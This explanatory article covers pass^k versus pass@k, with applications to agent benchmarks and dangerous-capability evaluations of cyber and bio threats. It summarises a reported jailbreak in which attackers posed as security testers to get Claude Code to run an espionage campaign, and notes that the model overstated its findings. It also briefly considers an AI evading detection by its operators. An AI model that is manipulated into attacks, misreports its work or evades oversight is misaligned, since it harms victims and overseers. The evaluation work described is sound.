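# Pass^k and threats that require an AI to succeed every time

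## What pass^k measures and how it differs from pass@k

Pass^k (said "pass hat k") is the probability that an AI system succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Most published scores instead report either the average success rate or pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. These measures can differ widely for the same system. If a model has an average success rate of 80% on a task and makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9997%, while the chance that all eight succeed is about 17%.

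All three numbers come from the same model, but someone who sees only one of them could think the model is nearly infallible or close to useless.

All three are based on the trial, which is one complete attempt by an AI system at one task, ending in success or failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026, uses the word in this sense. It distinguishes the trial from the task (the fixed problem, with its criteria for success) and from the grader (the logic that decides whether the trial met them). It also points out that testing an agent, a model that acts through software tools, means testing the model together with its harness, the surrounding program that gives it tools and returns their results. A success rate therefore applies to the model and harness together, and the same model may have a different rate in a better harness.

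Suppose now that a system succeeds at one task with probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Then:

- pass@1, the average success rate over single trials, is p;
- pass@k, the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed, is p^k.

One trial fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, which is p^k. Both equal p when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

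| Success rate per trial (pass@1) | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | practically 0% |
| 25% | 90% | 0.0015% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 66% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

A system needs a success rate of only 25% per trial to reach 90% on pass@8. To reach 90% on pass^8 it needs 98.7%. So pass@8 is good at telling weak systems apart and has almost nothing to offer once p passes one half, while pass^8 hardly moves until a system is already strong and then rises steeply. (Nobody knows p in practice. Evaluators have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of trials, which takes a little more care than putting an observed average into the formula.)

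Pass^k measures both consistency and ability, although people often call it a measure of consistency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency alone, scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time both score 0.36, and a model that always fails scores a perfect 1. On pass^8, the first two models score 17% and 0.0003%. Pass^k is more useful for questions about threats, since an attacker's tool that fails every time is perfectly consistent but harmless.

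The same researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score is broader than repeated success because it also covers how well a system holds up under changed conditions and how well it predicts its own failures. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that systems become more consistent as their average scores rise.

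### Where the two measures came from

Pass@k became standard in code generation, and the usual citation is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues. Programming tasks can come with unit tests, small automatic checks that a correct program passes. If a model writes a hundred candidate programs and one passes, the tests identify it, and the other ninety-nine have wasted only computing time. In that setting, the chance of at least one success is the natural thing to measure.

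Outside of generating code against tests, pass@k can overstate how reliable a system is. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, complains that the measure is "exponentially forgiving". Brooker's example is a twenty-sided die, which lands on any chosen number 5% of the time but has a pass@100 of 99.4%. People who use agents are not satisfied when something works once in ten tries. Brooker allows an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no humans in the loop, which fairly describes generating code against tests.

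Pass^k came from work on customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds such agents, proposed it in *τ-bench* in June 2024. A customer who wants to change a flight will not wait through eight attempts so that the airline can pick the best one. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, because they wrote that real agents "only have one chance to serve the user". Many customers also make the same request, so a company wants to know whether its agent will get it right each time.

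The benchmark tau-bench (short for tool-agent-user) has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read or change a database. The retail database holds 500 users and 1,000 orders. In one script, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The store's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and the correct outcome is to return only the bottle.

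A program grades each conversation by checking whether the final state of the database matches the single correct one and whether the agent's messages contained the required information (here, the two sums). It ignores how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could therefore pass despite breaking the policy, for example by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, since the database would still end up in the correct state.

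This set-up suits repeated trials because the script and the starting database stay the same and only the wording varies. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In the main experiments, the researchers set it to zero for the agent and one for the simulated customer. Much of the variation therefore came from the customer, so pass^k largely measured whether the agent could handle the same request worded differently.

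The best model Yao and colleagues tested was OpenAI's gpt-4o, which averaged 61.2% on retail and 35.2% on airline. Its pass^8 on retail was under 25%. If every task had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would be about 2%; the measured figure is much higher because the 115 tasks differ in difficulty. Yao and colleagues called such agents "quite inconsistent" in the first version of the paper and "terribly inconsistent" in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025.

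### Where models stand now

Those results are out of date. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese version of the benchmark and also ran recent models on the English version, with three trials per task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 87% on airline tasks and 81% on retail tasks after they corrected a scoring flaw. Some of the remaining gap is due to flaws in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the airline and retail tasks invalid, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

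Sierra released a second version, τ²-bench, in June 2025. It has a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, and the agent must talk the customer through using them. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%, an average high enough to guarantee a high pass^8. If the chance of failure is 0.9% per trial, the chance of any failure in eight trials is at most eight times that, or 7.2%, so pass^8 must be at least 92.8%. For an average of 85%, the same calculation gives a lower bound below zero, so evaluators have to measure repeated success directly for models in that range.

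The third version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, came out in March 2026 and added live voice conversations and a much harder banking domain, τ-Banking. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes this domain in detail. The agent has to find the relevant rules, and even some of its own tools, in a store of 698 documents, and a task needs about 19 of them on average. GPT-5.2 had the best average score at launch, 25.5%, and no combination of model and search method scored above 13.4% on pass^4.

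Some months later, GPT-5.5 led Sierra's *τ-knowledge* with 37.4% on pass@1 and 20.6% on pass^4. GPT-5.2 had scored 9.3% on pass^4 at launch. Dividing pass^4 by pass@1 gives the chance that a model that has solved a task once will solve it again on all of the next three trials. That was 36% for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the two models searched the documents slightly differently, but it suggests that GPT-5.5 solved more tasks and was also more reliable on the ones it could solve.

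In more recent results, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives Qwen3.8 Max an average score of 51.3%, with two other models within a point of it, but doesn't report pass^k. In the newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent has to build a customer-service agent for a business. The agents built by the strongest system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by experts.

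### Why tests for dangerous capabilities usually count one success

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone towards a biological weapon. The results are meant to inform a decision. The large developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, assessments help to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and a model that could enable serious harm gets additional safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an evaluation should also establish how the model's performance changes a credible threat pathway,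 which is the sequence of events that must happen for a capability to lead to harm.

Evaluators who do this work have a sound logical reason to look for the most a model can do. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that completes a task has conclusively shown that it has the capability, so a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

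METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives several reasons to try hard to draw out a model's best performance. Once a model is widely used, people will try many approaches that the evaluators never thought of. Someone might steal the model and train it further. A developer might even have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that evaluators may underestimate a model if they allow it too little computation per attempt.

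Pass@k fits this way of thinking, and developers have used it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' testing practices, reports pass@12 for hacking challenges and pass@5 for long written answers on virology. But tests of whether a model could improve AI systems usually used pass@1.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, adds the economic argument that a 1% success rate may not indicate low capability, because attempts can be cheap enough to run hundreds or thousands of times. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them at 1% give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. Brooker's complaint does not apply here, because one success in ten attempts would annoy a customer but is enough for a burglar to get into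 the house.

Some claims are about whether a model succeeds consistently. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a developer's report on hacking challenges, according to which "consistent success" is likely a minimum requirement for meaningful help with cyber operations, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. A high pass@12 would not show that a model meets this requirement. A model that solves a challenge on one trial in four has a pass@12 of 97%, but its chance of solving it twelve times in a row is less than one in ten million. A low pass@12, however, would show that a model does not succeed consistently, because pass^k can never be higher than pass@k.

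Using pass@k for a threat that needs unbroken success makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to unnecessary safeguards. Using pass^k for a threat that needs only one success makes a dangerous model look safe. For the model with an 80% success rate, given eight attempts, the evaluator would report 17% when the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is almost 100%. The right metric depends on the threat, so evaluators need to settle whether the danger depends on all k attempts succeeding before they run any trials.

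## Deciding whether a threat needs every attempt to succeed

For an ordinary product, the choice of measure depends on how much failure its users will tolerate. For a threat, it depends mostly on whether the attacker can try again after a failure. For example, a burglar can move on to another house after finding a door locked, but has to run after setting off an alarm.

An evaluator can determine whether a threat needs every attempt to succeed before running any trials, by listing the steps in the threat pathway and asking four questions. The first three apply to each step, and the last applies to the whole pathway.

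1. Can the attacker, or the AI system itself, see that the step failed?
2. Can it try the step again?
3. Does a failure alert defenders or destroy something irreplaceable?
4. How many targets are there, and how many of them must fall?

### Writing out the steps

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) wrote out the steps for nine kinds of cyberattack. They started from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. They dropped a tactic from a scenario if they could find no clear way that failing at it would ruin the attack. This is a good rule for any pathway, because attackers do some things only to improve their odds, and counting these as steps that must succeed makes the threat look less likely than it is.

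Murray and colleagues also separated the probability that a single attempt succeeds from the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) similarly lays out a cyberattack scenario that begins with the number of attackers and their yearly attempts, continues with three steps that each have a probability of success, and ends with the damage per successful attack. The separation matters because k could mean repeats of the whole attack or of one step within it, and the right measure may differ between the two.

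An attacker can often use more than one technique to carry out a step. Murray and colleagues combine the techniques using three rules. Under AND, every technique has to work. Under OR, only one has to work, and the attacker can try them all. Under CHOICE, only one has to work, but the attacker can try only one. Suppose a deceptive email gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 40% of the time. If the two are independent, an attacker who can try both gets in 58% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), while one who has to choose gets in at most 40% of the time.

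### What a failure costs the attacker

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that hacking is unusually well suited to repeated attempts because success is usually obvious. Deciphered text is readable, and a successful break-in gives the attacker new access. Without such a signal, someone who makes ten attempts has no way to choose among the results.

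Wei and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of environment. A non-stateful environment can be reset or exists in many identical copies, as when an attacker takes apart a program on their own computer or guesses passwords against a stolen file of hashes (passwords in scrambled form). A stateful environment retains the effects of earlier actions. For example, a website may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the address that sent a suspicious query. They set the number of attempts to one in stateful environments and allow repeated sampling in non-stateful ones.

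One attempt is sometimes too strict a limit. An attacker locked out of one account may have a hundred others to try. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can also scout a target, build a copy of it and improve their agent on the copy before trying the real attack once. In that case, the evaluator should allow a single attempt but use the success rate of an agent that has already practised, which may be much higher than the released model's.

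Even when an attacker can retry, a failed attempt may make the next one harder. An intruder who trips an alarm might be able to return the following week, but by then the defenders are watching more closely and have fixed the flaw. Assuming that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first would overstate the danger.

### Series, parallel and m-of-n pathways

Reliability engineers have standard models for systems whose parts can fail. McGraw-Hill's *Reliability* (2021), a textbook chapter, defines a series system as one that works only if all its components work, and a parallel system as one that works if at least one component does. A car needs both its engine and its transmission. If the engine works 95% of the time and the transmission 99%, both work 94% of the time. The car can stop with either its front or its rear brakes, so if each set works 99% of the time, at least one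 works 99.99% of the time. Some systems fall between these two because they need a minimum number of their components, such as a truck with eight tyres that can keep going on any four.

Threat pathways have the same three forms. In a series pathway, every step must succeed and one failure ends it. In a parallel pathway, one success among many attempts is enough. In an m-of-n pathway, at least m of the attacker's n attempts must succeed. (Textbooks usually call this k out of n; using m avoids a clash with the k in pass^k. Here n counts the attacker's attempts, which may differ from the number of trials an evaluator runs.) If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least m successes is

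Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = m to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. Setting m equal to n leaves only p^n, which is pass^k for k = n. Setting m to 1 gives pass@k.

Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance against each of five targets. The chance of at least one falling is 99%, at least three 68%, and all five 8%. An evaluator who knows the model's success rate exactly could still misjudge the threat by a factor of twelve by assuming the wrong number of targets must fall. The m-of-n form also suits an AI system that keeps itself running by replacing failed copies, since only some minimum number of copies has to survive.

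| What the threat requires | What a failure does | Pathway | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task succeeds k times in a row | Ends the attempt | Series | pass^k |
| k different steps all succeed | Ends the attempt | Series | End-to-end success, or the product of the step rates |
| One success among k attempts | Costs little, and the attacker notices it | Parallel | pass@k |
| At least m successes among n attempts | Leaves the other attempts unaffected | m-of-n | The formula above |
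| No fixed number, because each success adds harm | Leaves the other attempts unaffected | Many separate attacks | pass@1 times the number of attempts |

One pathway can contain several of these forms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models an attack as a series of phases that must all succeed, but treats initial access as parallel because either a deceptive email or a software flaw is enough to get in.

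The formulas assume that the attempts are independent. In an example of dependence from McGraw-Hill's chapter, heat from one component changes the temperature of another, and so its chance of working. For a series pathway, multiplying the steps' success rates still gives the exact result if each rate is conditional on all the earlier steps having succeeded. Anterola and colleagues define their rates this way.

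When several steps share a hidden cause, they can all succeed far more often than multiplying their success rates would suggest. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of two steps that both succeed whenever some background condition holds and both fail whenever it doesn't. If the condition holds 10% of the time, each step succeeds 10% of the time, and so does the whole chain. Multiplying the two rates would give 1%. Targets can also share a cause. If thirty companies run the same program with the same flaw, attacks on them will tend to succeed or fail together. Compared with independent attempts at the same average success rate, this makes it more likely that all thirty attacks succeed and less likely that at least one does.

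### Repeated tasks, chains of steps and complete runs

People use k for both the number of repeats of one task and the number of steps in a longer one, which causes confusion. Pass^k covers only repeats of one task. When a system has to complete k different steps, its chance of success is the product of k different success rates, one for each step.

Brooker recommends pass^k for agents whose users want several steps done and are happy only when all of them work. The comparison is fair in that pass^k shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the chance of completing every step does with the number of steps. But pass^k on one task matches that chance only if every step is as hard as the task. Using the average success rate across steps instead overestimates the chance whenever the steps' rates differ. For example, a model that succeeds 93% of the time on each of 31 steps and always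 fails one other step has an average rate of about 90%. Raising 90% to the 32nd power gives a 3.4% chance of completing all the steps, when the true chance is zero.

In an end-to-end trial, the model attempts the whole task, so its success rate already accounts for the need to complete every step. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten trials, an end-to-end success rate of about 60%. Raising 60% to the 32nd power because the attack has 32 steps would count the steps twice and give a rate of less than one in ten million.

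If the threat is one intrusion, the 60% is already the chance of success, and there is no further need for pass^k. If the threat requires several complete intrusions, pass^k applies to complete trials. A group that had to break into three power companies on the same night, with a 60% chance at each, would succeed at all three 22% of the time.

Where evaluators can run the whole task, the end-to-end rate is usually better evidence than a product of step rates, because it includes recovery from mistakes and routes the evaluators didn't list. Murray and colleagues note that a tactic can become easier within a single attack, because an intruder who has found one way to move between machines can use it again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that estimates built from separate milestones can understate end-to-end success. Such estimates can also overstate it, because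 tests of separate steps begin from states that the evaluators have prepared, which may be cleaner than the state a model would have reached on its own by step 20. Some tasks are too dangerous to run in full, so evaluators have only the step rates for them.

### A chain of 32 steps, with and without retries

Retries can raise the chance of completing a chain of steps more than a large improvement in the model can. If a chain has 32 steps, each with a 90% success rate, and any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing it is 0.9^32, or 3.4%. For an even chance, the model would need a 97.9% success rate on each step.

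If the attacker can retry each step once, sees every failure and loses nothing by it, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The 32-step chain then succeeds with probability 0.99^32, or 72%. For an even chance of finishing, each try now needs only an 85.4% success rate.

| Success rate per step | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
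| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

In this calculation, allowing one retry without penalty at each step has the same effect as raising the model's success rate on every step from 90% to 99%. Reliability engineers use a similar arrangement in machines. The engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a standby model in which a spare unit stays off until another unit fails, then replaces it. The spare helps only if something detects the failure and switches it on, and a retry likewise helps only if something detects the failed attempt and starts another.

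Each assumption about retries affects the 72% figure:

- If the attacker notices only half of the failures, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the chain 16% of the time.
- If the attacker notices every failure but each one has a one-in-five chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the chain succeeds 40% of the time.
- If eight of the 32 steps allow no retry and the other 24 allow one, the chain succeeds 34% of the time.

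The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model failed because it lacks some knowledge, it will probably fail again in the same way. Evaluators can check this by recording how often a second try succeeds after the first fails.

How much retries help also depends on how much progress a failure erases. A failure may send the attacker back to the start of the failed step, to the start of the whole chain, or to some point in between. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the chance that an attacker completes a chain of k steps in at most B attempts, counting each try at one step as an attempt. If each step succeeds with probability p and the overall chance is small, that chance is about B·p^k when every failure erases all progress, and about (Bp)^k / k! when failures erase none.

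Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, and the attacker can make twenty attempts in total. If any failure erases all progress, the attacker needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is below 0.2%. If completed steps survive later failures, any four successes among the twenty are enough, which makes this a 4-of-20 pathway with a 13% chance of success. Many real tasks fall between these cases because progress becomes safe only at certain points. For example, an intruder who has created a second account can lose the first and continue. The main obstacle is then the longest stretch without such a point. At 10% per step, getting through three steps in a row takes roughly a thousand attempts, while a single step takes about ten.

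Whether failures erase an attacker's progress affects what a test can establish. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times out of ten at each of four milestones. They calculated how many attempts a campaign could include while its chance of finishing stayed below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If failures erase all progress, the limit is 169 attempts by a simple bound and 185 by a computer-assisted proof. If the attacker keeps its progress, the limit is only ten. These figures depend on the model being no more likely to succeed in a real campaign than from the test's prepared starting points, and the test didn't check this.

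### An intrusion that one alarm ends

Suppose a group wants to stay inside one company's network for several months without anyone noticing. If the company's security staff spot the group once, they will cut off its access and search for anything it left behind. The group must succeed against this one target, and any step that touches the network can end the campaign, so the steps form a series pathway.

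Other parts of the same plan can tolerate failed attempts. An attacker guesses passwords against a stolen file on their own computers, where a wrong guess only uses electricity, so pass@k is the right measure for that step. For the intrusion as a whole, the most useful figure is the share of end-to-end trials in which the model reaches its goal without raising an alarm. A trial that raises an alarm should count as a failure even if the model reaches its goal. Pass@10 would be the wrong measure here because it gives the attacker up to nine retries, which the defenders would not allow.

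Pass^k is needed when a plan repeats one risky action. If the model has to log in to twenty similar machines and each login goes unnoticed 98% of the time, all twenty go unnoticed 67% of the time. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, if a single detection would lead them to shut it down.

Whether an intrusion needs every attempt to succeed depends on the defenders. Some organisations ignore alarms or take weeks to investigate them. An evaluator who assumes that any failed step ends the intrusion is assuming a well-run security team, and will underestimate the danger to organisations without one.

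### Attacks on many organisations

An attacker who wants access to an organisation, and doesn't much mind which one, is on a parallel pathway. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators got the model to take part by claiming to work for cybersecurity firms testing defences.

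People picked the targets, and the model worked on several at once, keeping a separate record for each. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data it took. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account. For example, a person would approve an attack on a weakness that the model had found.

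Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the attacks probably failed. The campaign still reached major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic doesn't give a success rate, but if it was 10% per target and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success among thirty targets would be 96%. The chance of thirty successes would be one in 10^30, so pass^30 would have made a working espionage tool look harmless.

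Pass@k is also a weak measure here, because each additional victim adds to the harm. If the success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, pass@30 would rise only from 96% to 99.9%, but the expected number of victims would double from three to six. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate expected harm as attempts per year, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. This calculation requires pass@1 and a good estimate of the number of attempts.

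The thirty targets were in parallel with one another, but continued access to Claude was in series with all of them, because every attack relied on it. The sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection, and Anthropic banned its accounts over the following ten days. An attacker running an openly available model on its own computers would not have had that weak point. Claude also often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Because it could not be relied on to detect its own failures, the operators had to check its results, which limited how much they could automate.

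### A physical procedure with scarce materials

Suppose someone is following a dangerous laboratory procedure with advice from an AI system, and has enough of a scarce ingredient for two attempts at the step that uses it. If each attempt succeeds half the time and a failure is obvious, the chance of getting through that step is 75%. If a failed batch looks just like a good one, the person will carry on with it and leave the second portion unused, so the chance drops to 50%. The largest sensible value of k is therefore the number of attempts the supply allows, and the extra attempts count only if the person can recognise a failure.

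The AI system's advice doesn't have to be right on every attempt, because a user can easily ask again. The pass@5 scores that developers have reported for written answers on virology suit a user who can recognise the one correct answer among five. A novice often can't, and may have to use up materials to find out which answer is right, so pass@1 is a more realistic measure for this user.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply their conditional success rates. Because every stage must succeed, help with one has a limited effect. Raising one stage's success rate from 50% to 100% can at most double the overall chance of success, which stays low if a later physical stage almost always fails.

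They give two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Someone may be able to acquire materials or carry out an attack by several routes, and an estimate based on only one of them is too low. Biological design tools and automated laboratories are also weakening the physical barriers. Anterola and colleagues say experts still disagree about how far one route can replace another, so the classification of these stages remains uncertain.

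### Which way each mistake errs

| Mistake | Estimated danger |
|---|---|
| Using pass^k when one success is enough | Too low |
| Using pass@k when one failure ends the attempt | Too high |
| Using pass^k when m of n successes are enough | Too low |
| Using pass@k when the threat needs several successes | Too high |
| Raising an end-to-end success rate to the number of steps | Too low |
| Multiplying step rates while ignoring possible retries or other routes | Too low |
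| Raising the average step rate to the number of steps | Too high |
| Counting retries after failures that the attacker cannot see or survive | Too high |

Several of these mistakes can occur together and partly cancel out, so a plausible final number is weak evidence that the method was right. If an evaluator can't answer one of the four questions, most often whether defenders would notice a failed step, it is better to report the result under both answers. For the chain of 32 steps at 90%, the result would be 3.4% if defenders catch every failure, and 72% if they miss every failure and the attacker gets one retry per step. More trials of the model would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about the defenders.

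## Running the trials and estimating pass^k

If a threat needs k successes in a row, an evaluator can run the same task n times, count the c trials that succeed, and estimate pass^k from n and c. Raising a success rate to the power k turns a small error in that rate into a large error in pass^k. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 60% chance of ten successes in a row, while a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance, and ten trials are too few to distinguish the two.

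### Setting up the trials

Every trial should be a fresh attempt at the same task with the same model, tools, budget and grader. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, running 20 trials per model on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Every trial of a task had the same instructions, tools, simulated customer and checks, and the software reset the databases between trials so that nothing a model did in one could affect the next. In a hacking test, testers should rebuild the network between trials, because an account left over from one trial would make the next one easier.

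The budget is the limit on steps, time or computation per trial. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent in 19 simulated conversations, 14 of which ended because they reached the step limit. One payment task took three steps with an impatient customer and all fifteen allowed steps with an anxious one. If the evaluator's budget is smaller than a real attacker's, some trials will fail only because they run out of budget, and pass^k will fall faster than the average success rate.

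The choice of grader can matter even more. In the same test, a language model that judged the quality of the conversation failed the agent on one pairing of task and customer. Agarwal and colleagues reran that pairing 16 times with a different model as the customer, checking only whether the agent reached the goal, and the agent succeeded every time. A company could reasonably use either definition of success. For a threat, success should mean whatever the attacker needs, which may include raising no alarm.

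Evaluators can also count the wrong thing as a trial. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that each submit one program. The first program passes four of ten unit tests and the second passes two of five. Treating each unit test as a trial gives the agents pass@5 scores of 97.6% and 100%, although each made only one attempt and passed 40% of its tests. Counting the steps of an attack as separate trials would be the same mistake.

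The threat determines k, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing any results. A plan with twenty risky logins has a k of 20. Someone who picks k afterwards can get almost any result they want, because the usual estimate for eight successes in ten trials is 80% at k = 1 and 2% at k = 8. One trial per task is not enough to estimate pass^k when k is above 1. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents repeatedly and found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between pass@k and pass^k.

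Like the steps of an attack, trials can share hidden conditions, even after a careful reset. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives a common prompt template and leftover cached data as examples, and proves that such sharing can raise pass^k above p^k but never lower it below. Suppose a model always succeeds on days when the target server is fast and succeeds 60% of the time on slow days, and half of all days are slow. Its average success rate is 80%, and 0.8^8 is 17%. But if all eight attempts fall on the same day, the chance that they all succeed is 51%. An evaluator who ran ten trials on one fast day might conclude that the model never fails. An evaluator who suspects that trials share conditions like these should spread them over several days and estimate pass^k separately for each kind of day before averaging.

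### Two estimates from the same trials

Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it for one task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k), as before, counts the ways to choose k trials out of n. (For a benchmark, they then average over its tasks.) The formula gives the share of all k-sized sets of trials that contain only successes. Ten trials contain 210 different sets of four. If eight of the ten succeeded, 70 of those sets have no failure in them, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. There are 45 sets of eight, and only one of them avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

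This estimator is unbiased, meaning that if the ten-trial test were repeated many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass^k. This is because the k attempts in any one set are independent, so the probability that they all succeed is p^k, and averaging over sets doesn't change the expected value.

The obvious alternative is the plug-in estimate, (c/n)^k, which puts the observed success rate into the formula p^k. For eight successes in ten trials, the two estimates drift apart as k grows:

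| k | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 33% | 41% |
| 6 | 13% | 26% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 17% |
| 9 | 0% | 13% |

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because it in effect draws k results from the n trials with replacement, so one success can count several times. For example, suppose the true success rate is 50%, so pass^2 is 25%, and the evaluator runs two trials. A quarter of the time both succeed and the plug-in estimate is 100%. Half the time only one succeeds and the estimate is 25%. Otherwise it is zero. The plug-in estimate therefore averages 37.5%, which is above the true 25%. The unbiased estimate is 100% when both trials succeed and zero otherwise, so it averages 25%.

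*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) traces the bias to the shape of the curve p^k, which gets steeper as p rises. A lucky result therefore raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For example, if the true success rate is 80%, pass^8 is 17%. The plug-in estimate would be 43% after nine successes in ten trials and 6% after seven, which average 24%. The average over all possible results of ten trials, weighted by their probability, is 29%.

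### Why the estimate is so noisy when k is close to n

Being right on average is a weak guarantee for someone who will run the test once. These are the results that a model with a true success rate of 80% could produce in ten trials:

| Successes in ten trials | Chance of this result | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 100% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |

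The estimates average 17%, which is correct, but the evaluator will see only one of them. The most likely result is eight successes, which gives an estimate about one-eighth of the correct value.

Agarwal and colleagues use this case as their example, but they misread the 2.2% as the probability that an agent with eight successes in ten trials will satisfy eight users in a row. The 2.2% is actually the share of eight-trial subsets of this ten-trial test that exclude its two failures. An agent with a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row would satisfy about 62% of users, but this one satisfied 80%. A much better guess for the next eight users is about 17%, and even that is very uncertain. For a dangerous capability, the misreading errs on the unsafe side, because it would lead someone to think the model could almost never succeed eight times in a row.

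A single trial can change the estimate a lot. In their own experiments, they ran 16 trials for each pairing of task and customer. On one task, an agent that succeeded 15 times had an estimated pass^8 of 50%, and an agent that succeeded 14 times had 23%. In general, with n trials, the first failure lowers the estimate from 100% to 1 − k/n.

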